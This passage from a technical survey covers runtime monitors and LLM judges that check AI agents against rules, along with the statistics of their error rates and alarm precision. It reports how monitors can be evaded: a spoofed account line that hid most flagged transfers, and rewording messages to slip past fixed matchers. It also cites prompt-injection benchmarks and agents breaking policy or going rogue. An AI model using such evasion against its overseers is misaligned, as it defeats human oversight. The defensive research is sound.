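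A common summary converts the average correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The ten open judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had ρ = 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had ρ = 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. This effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so no number of judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be equivalent to even two independent ones. The effective number measures how much information the votes contain and does not predict the accuracy of the majority. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8 because the two groups shared few errors. But the vote of all eleven was right in 91.5% of cases, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the open models were much less accurate.

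*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority among 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was ρ = 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, about the same as the best single judge, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Some of the errors are matters of opinion, because Kohli chose a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most.

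Li and Hai give a formula for the error that remains with an unlimited number of judges. In their model each judge's decision depends on a hidden score, which is partly common to all judges and partly its own. If each judge is right with probability p and the scores have correlation ρ, the majority of infinitely many judges is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This ρ is a correlation between scores and is usually higher than the correlation between errors. For open models from different families, Li and Hai measured an average of about 0.6. With p = 90%, the formula gives 4.9%, so even an unlimited vote would remove only half of the errors.

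The labeler can also share errors with the agent it monitors. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others and found that each judge gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after correcting for the graded models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. If an agent mistakes an incomplete identity check for a complete one, a labeler built on the same model may well report *verified*.

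### Choosing how many votes a label needs

Instead of using a majority vote, a labeler can report a proposition only if all judges agree, which lowers α and raises β, or if at least one judge reports it, which raises α and lowers β. Li and Hai found that choosing the required number of votes based on the loss from each type of error reduced the total loss by 16% compared with always using a majority. About four fifths of the gain came from accounting for these losses, and the rest from modeling the correlation between judges. They estimated the correlation separately for cases where the right answer was "yes" and cases where it was "no", because judges may share spurious labels more than missed ones, or vice versa.

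For the refund rule, a spurious *verified* can hide an unverified refund, so it makes sense to require all judges to agree on that label. Suppose each of three judges reports a spurious *verified* at 1% of turns. If their errors were independent, all three would make this error together at one turn in a million, and the chance of hiding an unverified refund at turn 40 would fall from 32% to about 0.004%. If all three make it together at 0.6% of turns, the chance falls only to 21%.

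Requiring all three judges to agree also raises the miss rate, β. If each judge independently misses 10% of real verifications, β rises to 27%, and more proper refunds trigger false alarms. If all three judges miss the same 6% of verifications and their remaining misses are independent, β rises only to 17%. Shared errors therefore reduce both the benefit and the harm of requiring unanimity, and a company can't tell which rule is better for a label without measuring how often its judges fail together.

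## Tests of complete monitors with automatic labels

Error rates for single labels give only an indirect estimate of how often a verdict will be wrong. Some researchers have measured this directly by running the labeler and monitor together and scoring the verdicts. Alamdari and colleagues did this for TRAC and compared it with language-model judges, which read a whole log and identify on their own where the agent broke a rule.

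### TRAC in three text environments

The logs came from three simulated worlds. In a delivery puzzle, one truck with four loading areas has to deliver 20 packages under 27 constraints. A cooking game has four rules, one of which lets the agent take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. In a simulated house, the agent has to use a thermometer and follow five rules, one of which forbids putting a substance into a box before measuring its temperature. Several language models played in these worlds and sometimes broke the rules even though they were told to follow them.

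The researchers ran each method 40 times and compared its verdicts with those of a reference monitor. The reference was TRAC itself with exact labels, which ordinary code read from the state of the simulation. TRAC's score therefore reflects only its label errors. If a formula fails to express its rule, both monitors use the same faulty formula and the score doesn't change.

They also report the accuracy of each labeler:

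| Labeler | Delivery puzzle | Cooking game | Simulated house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper doesn't define "accuracy", so the 0.78 it reports for the delivery world could mean very different things. Suppose the delivery rules use 30 propositions. If 0.78 is the share of individual labels that are right, the labeler makes six or seven errors per step on average. It could instead be the share of steps with no errors. If only one of the 30 propositions is true at a typical step, a labeler that marks every proposition false gets 97% of individual labels right, almost as good as the scores in the other two worlds. Whatever the definition, one accuracy figure per world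 isn't enough to determine α and β for each proposition.

In the delivery puzzle, all six models scored within two points of each other, although Gemini 2.5 Pro is far more capable than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. This suggests a common cause, which may be the prompt. The models had to judge whether the current action satisfies a proposition, but some rules depend on facts that earlier actions established, such as whether a loading area is free. If so, the models share most of their errors, and a vote among them would not help.

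Alamdari and colleagues chart the verdict scores without listing the numbers, so the paper doesn't show exactly how much worse verdicts get when labels are 78% rather than 98% accurate. But they report that TRAC with a language model as labeler scored highest in all three worlds, including the one with the worst labels. That is possible because many wrong labels don't affect any verdict.

The verdict score is F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of real cases the monitor reports):

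F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score here counts correct "satisfied" verdicts as well as correct "violated" ones. Suppose the reference reports 90 satisfactions and 10 violations. A monitor that finds all the satisfactions but only half of the violations, with no false reports, scores 0.97. A company that wants to catch violations needs separate counts for the two verdicts.

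### Small labelers against large judges

The same experiment provides the best argument for combining a labeler with a formal monitor. Small models that only labeled single steps for TRAC matched or beat the largest models that judged whole logs. One version of the judges received examples of compliance and violation for each rule, plus the exact list of true propositions at every step, with an instruction to treat the list as ground truth. This did not reliably raise its score. The judges' main problem was apparently keeping track of order and timing, which a formal monitor does without error, rather than misreading events. Splitting the work also takes less compute, since a small model can do the labeling.

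The choice of reference may have exaggerated the judges' errors. The reference was the version of TRAC that also resets after "satisfied", which can report false violations even when every label is correct. A judge that correctly called such a case compliant would be marked wrong. Whether this affected the thermometer rule, for example, depends on whether *measured* stays true after the measurement. The paper states the rule only in English, so one would have to check the published code to find out.

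A second set of tests avoids this problem and isolates the judges' reasoning about time. Alamdari and colleagues generated lists of random events, such as a red oval seen next to a deer, and asked the judges whether each list satisfied a rule. Half did. The simple rule was that event A happens and event B happens at some later step. The gap between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Small models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps and eventually did little better than guessing, while the leading models stayed accurate. With a more complex rule, a tree of alternatives with 16 possible paths, the leading models also got worse as the gap grew.

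Accuracy also fell when the judges had to check up to 20 rules at once or when each step described more objects. Rewriting the rules in more precise English, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably help.

These tests excluded TRAC because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct. With a real labeler, long traces are a problem for a formal monitor too. If B should follow A within 1,000 steps but doesn't, the chance that a spurious B hides the violation is 63% even at α = 0.1%. In the random lists, each event is spelled out in fixed words, so a simple text search could label them perfectly, which is rarely possible in conversations.

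The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and the judges worked without tools. Newer models are much stronger, so the judges' disadvantage may have shrunk. A judge that can run code could also write and run a temporal check, which would make it a labeler combined with a formal monitor. Alamdari and colleagues list monitors written by language models as future work.

The experiments were also easier for the labeler than a customer conversation would be. The agent's actions were short commands, such as loading a package or opening a door, the rules involved few kinds of events, and nobody tried to disguise an action. Software compiled the delivery rules from a planning competition, but the researchers wrote the formulas for the other two worlds by hand. A company would have to write its formulas by hand too, or check a model's translation. The researchers warn that it may be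 hard to find a formula for a vaguely worded requirement, or to list every proposition that matters.

In a final experiment, the monitor stepped in before a violation. At each step it sampled continuations to estimate the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk was too high, it chose the best of five alternative outputs, reminded the agent of the rule, or handed the step to a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. In every combination of model and world, at least one of the three methods lowered the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. The best method varied, so a company would have to test all three on its own agent.

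### Rules that need several labels to agree

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned labeler with fixed text matching. Its monitor looks for multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give harmful help by spreading the request over several messages. The labeler has 52 matchers, which search for features such as dangerous topics, numbered instructions, quantities and refusals. Further fixed rules combine the matches into 15 propositions, of which two describe the conversation so far, six the user's message and seven the reply. Because the labeler contains no model, the same conversation always gets the same labels, and the whole process takes about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor.

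Ten rules describe forbidden patterns, four within a single turn and six across two consecutive turns. One of them raises an alarm if, in the same turn,

- the user pursues a harmful objective,
- the user asks how to carry it out,
- the reply has substantive content,
- the reply gives procedural detail, and
- the reply is not an effective refusal.

Li and colleagues designed the rules so that no single proposition can decide a verdict and every alarm requires evidence that the assistant helped. Otherwise the monitor would flag a chemistry teacher who mentions explosives, or a user whose harmful request the model refused. Separate propositions also let a reviewer see which facts led to an alarm. With a single proposition called "harmful reply", the labeler would make the whole judgment and the reviewer couldn't see those facts.

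Requiring agreement makes false alarms rarer and missed violations more common. With α = 1% and independent errors, a harmless turn would get all four positive labels by mistake about once in 100 million turns. But if the labeler misses each true proposition with probability 10% and reports a spurious refusal with probability 1%, the rule misses 35% of real violations (1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.99). SpecGuard compensates with overlapping rules, several of which accept any one of four kinds of detail in the reply. A violation that continues for several turns also gives the monitor more chances to catch it.

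The protection against false alarms is weaker than the number of propositions suggests, because one piece of evidence can activate several of them. In the paper's mapping, a request for a false claim counts as both a harmful objective and a request for execution, and a reply that delivers a false claim counts as both substantive content and targeted content. Another of the ten rules requires exactly these four propositions and no refusal, so two wrong matches are enough to trigger it. This might happen if someone asks for a list of common myths and the reply quotes them. With α = 1% for each match, two independent errors coincide once in 10,000 turns, compared with once in 100 million for four. A confusing topic could also easily cause both wrong matches, in which case the errors would not be independent.

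Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations from three sets and compared it with four open guard models. The table gives the share of violating conversations that each system detected, followed by its false-alarm rate:

| System | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 98.4% / 2.8% | 96.9% / 10.7% | 90.7% / 3.6% |
| GuardReasoner | 62.7% / 3.0% | 47.5% / 1.8% | 58.3% / 6.5% |
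| WildGuard | 29.2% / 1.2% | 48.8% / 0.9% | 53.9% / 2.2% |
| BingoGuard | 22.4% / 1.2% | 15.9% / 1.8% | 5.6% / 7.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 8.7% / 0.7% | 9.5% / 0.2% | 13.5% / 1.7% |

SpecGuard detected far more violations than any of the guards, but the guards read one turn at a time, so they could not connect a request with an earlier one. The comparison did not include a large language model that reads the whole conversation, which would have been a stronger baseline.

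The researchers also ran the single-turn rules alone on the same labels to measure what the other six rules, which span turns, contribute. On the English set, adding those six rules caught 172 more violating conversations, about 9% of the total, and raised only 14 more false alarms, so the formal part of the monitor clearly helps. The single-turn rules caused most of the false alarms, about 160 of 175.

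The English conversations average only five turns. If false alarms kept accumulating at the same rate, 68% of harmless 50-turn conversations would trigger one. This estimate is pessimistic for an ordinary product, because SafeDialBench was built to test safety and its harmless conversations are probably harder to judge than most customer chats.

The scores on SafeMTData are also hard to interpret. In this dataset, every conversation from a particular attack method counts as a violation, even if the model refused at the end. SpecGuard's rules are meant to detect harmful help, so if wrong automatic labels triggered an alarm on a conversation with no harmful help, the alarm would still count as a success.

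Li and colleagues prove that SpecGuard's verdict follows correctly from its labels. They also confirmed this on 5,000 random label sequences, where a checker reproduced the evidence for every alarm. As with TRAC, the proof does not cover the step from text to labels. They write that they evaluate missing and spurious propositions separately, but the paper contains no error rates for them, so it is unclear whether the labels are accurate or the overlapping rules compensate for many errors. The tests also do not include an attacker who knows the matchers and rewords messages to avoid them. Such an attacker could try many phrasings and reuse any that worked, because the labels are deterministic.

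### Reading tool calls instead of text

When the agent acts through tool calls, the monitor can avoid most of these labeling problems. Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, compares names, arguments and database entries before each call runs. If a call would break a rule, the system makes the model generate another one. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, agents with open models followed the policies 38% of the time on average without a guardrail. They followed them 74% of the time with DynaGuard, a language model that checks the agent's output against a written policy, and 100% of the time with Agent-C. Agent-C also raised compliance from 77% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 84% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks than without it.

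This result depends on formulas that match the policy. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Agent-C looked up the original payment method and blocked the refund. But for gift cards, the printed formula checks only that the payment method's identifier contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check that the customer owns the card, so the monitor could allow a refund to someone else's gift card even with exact labels.

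Tool calls can also need a labeler. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) writes its rules about kinds of actions instead of particular functions, so that they can work for any agent. Each of the five rules requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The labeler assigns each function to a kind by looking for keywords in its name. It got 47 of 54 hand-labeled names completely right.

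The researchers applied these rules to recorded runs from two attack benchmarks: AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, and STAC, where they combine harmless-looking calls into a harmful sequence. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs (36 of 123). The researchers consider this good enough for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

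Their checks separate logic errors from labeling errors unusually well. Four monitor programs, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, used the same STAC labels and flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks. But changing how function names map to kinds of actions moved the detection rate between 61.7% and 73.1%. An early version of the labeler treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval and found it in unrelated function names for the chat program Slack. These false approvals could hide violations, just as a false *verified* does in the refund rule. After the researchers fixed this and a second keyword error, the detection rate in AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

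Most of the false alarms instead arose because the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, since the user states a task once and sends no further messages. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore forbids every transfer, and the monitor flags every customer who legitimately pays a bill. Kekatos and colleagues improved on this with a rule that uses information the logs do contain. It flags a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared in the account data before. On the banking tasks, this lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24% (from 11 to 6 of 25), but it also lowered detection from 79% to 70%.

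An attacker can exploit this rule by inserting a false label. The researchers added one line to the text the agent reads, formatted like an account entry and naming the attacker as a known recipient. This hid 94% of the transfers the monitor would otherwise have flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if a lookup made by the agent itself had returned the name. The attack no longer worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. On ordinary logs, both versions of the rule gave identical results, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness.

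*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to check an agent's plan before any tool runs. The system records where each piece of data comes from and assigns the lowest trust to values that a language model extracted from outside text. A rule can then forbid sending money to a recipient extracted this way, without a labeler having to decide whether the text looks suspicious. The system also assumes that a loop in the plan may repeat any number of times, which keeps it from missing violations but can make it reject safe plans. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also checks sequences of tool calls against temporal rules and uses the results to score an agent's compliance without a language-model judge.

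Like ContrAgent, these monitors can't check rules about what a text means, such as "greet the customer warmly" or "do not promise a refund before verification". Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the STAC cases are harmful only because of a text's content. On R-Judge, a benchmark where most of the unsafe cases involve problems such as bad advice or leaked private information, their rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones.

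Even an approval often exists only in the conversation. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations, where the policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of them, they found that the customer explicitly gave permission before such a change. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval, so a monitor that reads only tool calls would treat all of these changes as unapproved.

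A company can choose the label source separately for each proposition. Suppose it requires every identity check to go through a database function, so the tool log records *verified* without error. It uses a text labeler only to find refunds promised in the chat. With α = 1% and β = 10%, the chance of missing an unverified promise at turn 40 falls from 40% to 10%, because a spurious *verified* can no longer make the promise look permitted. If the customer passes the check at turn 3, only a spurious *refund* in the first two turns can cause a false alarm, with probability 2%. But in a 50-turn conversation where nobody asks for money and the agent never needs to check an identity, the false-alarm rate is still 39.5%.

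## Reading an alarm when violations are rare and error rates are estimates

A company that receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the agent broke the rule. That probability depends on the base rate, which is the share of conversations that break the rule, as well as on the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate alone is not enough because it covers only conversations that obey the rule.

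### From error rates to precision

Write θ for the base rate, D for the share of violating conversations that raise an alarm, and F for the false-alarm rate. A randomly chosen conversation is a violation with an alarm with probability θD, and a compliant conversation with an alarm with probability (1 − θ)F. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are true, called the precision, is

precision = θD / (θD + (1 − θ)F).

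Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 breaks the rule, D is 95% and F is 5%. Of 100,000 conversations, 100 break the rule and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 produce 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are true, a precision of 1.9%.

Catching every violation would raise precision only to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be true, F would have to fall to about 0.1%. Under the rule that *p* never happens, the classifier could then produce only about one spurious label in 53,000 turns. The monitor in the worked refund case had a precision of 42%, but only because the agent broke the rule in 9.1% of conversations. With the same D and F and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision would be 0.7%.

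Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for intrusions in computer logs. Axelsson's example is a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both but also flags one harmless event in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms are true. For two thirds of its alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000.

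Monitors often look better in published tests because violations are common there. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge catches 95.4% of the cases in which an agent goes rogue and flags 5.6% of the others, almost the same error rates as in the example above. About 60% of its alarms are true because 8.1% of the test cases are rogue. If 1 in 1,000 were rogue, 1.7% of its alarms would be true. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a base rate of 8%. Its targets are a precision of at least 70% and at most 25% missed cases, and no model met both. At that base rate, a monitor that misses exactly 25% would need a false-alarm rate of 2.8% or less to reach 70% precision.

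*HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models on finding bad citations. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so it flags a bad citation only about twice as readily as a good one. At any given base rate, the tool with the higher D/F is more precise, but its precision changes with the base rate. *HALLMARK* also warns against mixing units. The share of papers with a bad citation is well above the share of citations that are bad, so combining the first with a per-citation false-alarm rate would overstate a tool's precision. The same mistake is easy to make with conversations and turns.

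### What to do with the alarms

At 10,000 conversations a day, the monitor with D = 95% and F = 5% sends its reviewers about 509 alarms, of which nine or ten are real. At three minutes each, the alarms take about 25 hours a day to read. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. Reviewers who have dismissed 50 alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one even if it is real.

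*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive and that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a response. For recorded conversations, a company can run a second check on everything the monitor flags. If the second check has the same error rates as the monitor and its errors are independent of the monitor's, it keeps 90 of the 95 real alarms and 250 of the 4,995 false ones, which raises the precision to 27%. If it repeats half of the false alarms because both checks misclassify the same phrasing, the precision is only about 3.5%.

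When blocking is automatic, no reviewer checks the alarms first, so the example monitor would block 53 compliant conversations for every violation it stops. Blocking is worthwhile only if one violation does more harm than 53 wrongful blocks. That may be true if a block only makes the agent repeat the identity check, but probably not if it cuts the customer off.

### A threshold for each proposition

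Whether a stricter threshold is worth the extra missed labels depends on the proposition's role in the rule and how many conversations are exposed to each error.

A hypothetical dataset has 100,000 conversations of 50 turns each. In 30,000 of them, the agent verifies the customer and then immediately grants a refund. In another 100, the agent grants a refund at turn 40 without any verification. The remaining 69,900 contain neither a verification nor a refund. The table compares three invented thresholds for the *verified* label, assuming for now that every *refund* label is right.

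| Threshold for *verified* | α | β | Improper refunds hidden | False alarms about proper refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 2% | 86 | 600 |
| Medium | 1% | 10% | 32 | 3,000 |
| Strict | 0.1% | 20% | 4 | 6,000 |

(The last column ignores cases where a spurious *verified* happens to replace a missed one.)

Changing the threshold from lenient to medium catches 54 more improper refunds and adds 2,400 false alarms, or about 44 per additional refund caught. Changing it from medium to strict catches another 29 and adds about 105 false alarms for each. If a review costs $5, the medium threshold pays off once an undetected improper refund costs more than about $220, and the strict threshold pays off above about $525.

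For *refund*, a spurious label can cause a false alarm in any of the 69,900 conversations without a verification. There are about 27,600 false alarms at α = 1% and about 3,400 at α = 0.1%. If the stricter threshold also raises β from 10% to 20%, the monitor misses ten more of the 100 improper refunds but avoids about 2,400 false alarms for each additional miss. The stricter threshold is therefore better unless a missed improper refund costs more than about $12,000.

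An engineer who can't say how much worse one kind of error is than the other can set a limit on one and minimize the other. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks its policies. Pinterest tunes the prompt to minimize false positives while keeping recall above a set level. When 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong.

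### How many checks an error rate needs

These choices depend on α and β, which the company can only estimate from hand-checked examples. A labeler with error rate α gets all n independent labels right with probability (1 − α)^n. This drops below 5% when α is above about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the engineer checks n labels and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n.

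To keep false alarms under "*p* never happens" to 5% over 50 turns, α must not exceed about 0.1%. Showing that α is this low takes about 3,000 checks if none turns up an error, about 4,600 with one error, and about 6,100 with two. Showing that α is low enough for 50% precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would take almost 160,000 error-free checks.

A spurious *refund* can only be at a turn where the labeler reported a refund, so people can run the labeler on 160,000 turns and read only those where it reports one. This shortcut doesn't work for missed labels, which are among the turns it did not report.

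The 3/n bound also assumes independent errors, and 3,000 turns from 60 conversations won't satisfy that if errors persist from one turn to the next. A bound on the false-alarm rate per conversation doesn't need independence between turns. If all 60 conversations are compliant and the monitor raises no alarm on any of them, that rate is at most about 3/60, or 5%, with 95% confidence. This takes the same amount of reading, but the result holds only for this rule.

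### Too few violations to test on

To show that a monitor misses at most 5% of violations, a company has to test it on about 60 violating conversations, and the monitor has to catch them all. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a violation, a random sample would need about 60,000 conversations to include that many. Staff can stage violations instead, but these may be easier or harder for the labeler to recognize than real ones.

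Dobi and colleagues sample more heavily where violations are likely. An item's chance of entering the daily sample depends on its number of views and on a risk score from another model, but every item has some chance, however low its score. To keep the risk score from biasing the result, they divide each item's contribution by its chance of selection.

Suppose a risk score puts 5,000 of 100,000 conversations in a high-risk group that contains 80 of the 100 violations. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain about two violations, whereas sampling 1,000 from each group would yield about 16. When estimating the total, each violation found in the high-risk group counts as 5 and each one found in the low-risk group counts as 95. The drawback is that a single violation found in the low-risk group can double the estimate.

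### Error rates that change after launch

A vendor may update the model behind a labeler without announcing it. If alarms then become more frequent, the company can't tell whether the agent or the labeler has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set, a collection of items that people labeled before launch. The labeler scores these items at regular intervals. Because the items and their human labels stay the same, only a change in the labeler can shift the results.

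The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bettor's money isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. A team can therefore check the total after every item without pushing the chance of a false alarm above 5%. An ordinary 5% significance test, run after every item, raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's streams without a change. The anchor method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

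A fixed set can't reveal that the labeler fails on a new kind of conversation, because it contains no conversations of that kind, so people have to label recent ones. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few new human labels in each round with many labels from a second model, and use the human labels to correct the second model's bias. Their method raises an alarm when the average error since launch exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance, after allowing for uncertainty in both. They prove a limit on the probability that the method ever raises a false alarm.

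The method averages over the whole period since launch, so it is slow to detect late changes. If a labeler has a 1% error rate for 50 weeks and then a 5% error rate, the average takes 17 more weeks to exceed 2%, even when the company knows every error.

Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest are suspicious of a sudden rise in measured violations because, when violations are rare, label errors mostly push the figure up. Before accepting the rise as real, they relabel the same items and have experts check the ones that affect the result most.

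### Correcting a reported violation rate

An audit often has to say how frequently an agent breaks a rule, without deciding which conversations did. For this purpose a monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. The share of conversations with an alarm, A, has two parts:

A = θD + (1 − θ)F.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (A − F) / (D − F).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. If a monitor with D = 95% and F = 5% raises an alarm in 590 of 10,000 conversations, the estimated violation rate is (5.9% − 5%) / 90%, or 1.0%. Reporting the raw 5.9% would overstate the rate almost sixfold. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when the false-positive rate is more than about a tenth of the measured rate, and in this example it is 85% of the measured rate.

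The corrected figure is much less certain than you would expect from 10,000 conversations. If D and F were known exactly, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.5% to 1.5%. If instead F is estimated from 20 false alarms in 400 hand-checked compliant conversations, and D from 95 alarms in 100 violating ones, the interval runs from 0% to 3.4%. Almost all of the added width comes from the uncertainty in F.

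*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is this large because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

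The formula gives a negative violation rate whenever A is below F. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers are similar, and sets the corrected share to zero if the judge accepts fewer than 3.2% of pairs, which is its measured false-positive rate (three errors in 94 checked pairs). With so few checks, the true rate could be as high as about 9%, so the study redraws the error rates at random when it calculates confidence intervals.

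### When the monitor is weak

The correction divides by D − F, a quantity called Youden's J, so a small J magnifies every error. Suppose 1% of conversations break the rule and an auditor estimates F one percentage point too low. The corrected rate is then 2.1% for the monitor with D = 95% and F = 5%, and 10% for one with D = 60% and F = 50%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly correcting for a judge's errors can go wrong when two models are compared. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting these verdicts with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so no single set of error rates could fit both.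 With separate error rates, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

A company that measures D and F on its old agent and reuses them for a new one could likewise report that violations fell when they actually rose. Fiedler recommends publishing J with a confidence interval for each model, and weakening the conclusion if J is low or differs between models.

### Prediction-powered inference

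Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the alarm rate without estimating D and F. People check a random sample of conversations, and PPI subtracts the amount by which the alarm rate exceeds the violation rate in that sample. Suppose the monitor flags 5.9% of the unchecked conversations and 6.0% of a checked sample of 500, and people find violations in 1.0% of that sample. The estimated violation rate is 5.9% − (6.0% − 1.0%) = 0.9%.

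A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human count and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the two alarm rates, giving 1.0% + λ(5.9% − 6.0%). The software chooses λ to make the result as precise as possible. Setting λ = 0 gives the human count, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI.

The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, calculated from the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The calculation assumes 10,000 conversations, 500 of them chosen at random and checked by hand, and a monitor with D = 95% and F = 5%.

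| Method | 1% of conversations break the rule | 30% break it |
|---|---|---|
| Human count of the 500 alone | ±0.9 | ±4.0 |
| PPI++ | ±0.8 | ±2.0 |
| PPI | ±2.0 | ±2.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.2 | ±2.4 |

All three corrections improve on the human count when violations are common. When violations are rare, PPI++ barely helps and the other two make the estimate worse, because most alarms are false and add more noise than information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the range of violation rates in which Rogan–Gladen beats a human count with the same number of labels. For this monitor, the range is about 6% to 94%, even if the monitor can read an unlimited number of conversations.

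Results on real data are similarly discouraging. Both teams used Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, to estimate how often one model wins. Chen and colleagues had 41 to 49 human labels for each pair of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Their 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The human labels alone would give an interval roughly 25 points wide, so the judges added no visible precision.

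Lee and colleagues used the Rogan–Gladen estimator with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and got 95% intervals 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they tested on this task was accurate enough to beat a human count, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI when violations are rare. PPI requires the hand-checked conversations to have the same base rate as the rest, whereas Rogan–Gladen requires only that D and F be the same. Suppose a company fills half of its hand-checked set with violations to have enough of them. With a 5% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor's misses and false alarms in that set cancel out, so PPI makes no correction and gives 5.9% instead of 1.0%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 1.0%, provided the added violations are as easy to detect as ordinary ones. If the company knows each conversation's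 chance of selection, it can also correct PPI by weighting the sample, as Dobi and colleagues do.

### Proving that violations are below a limit

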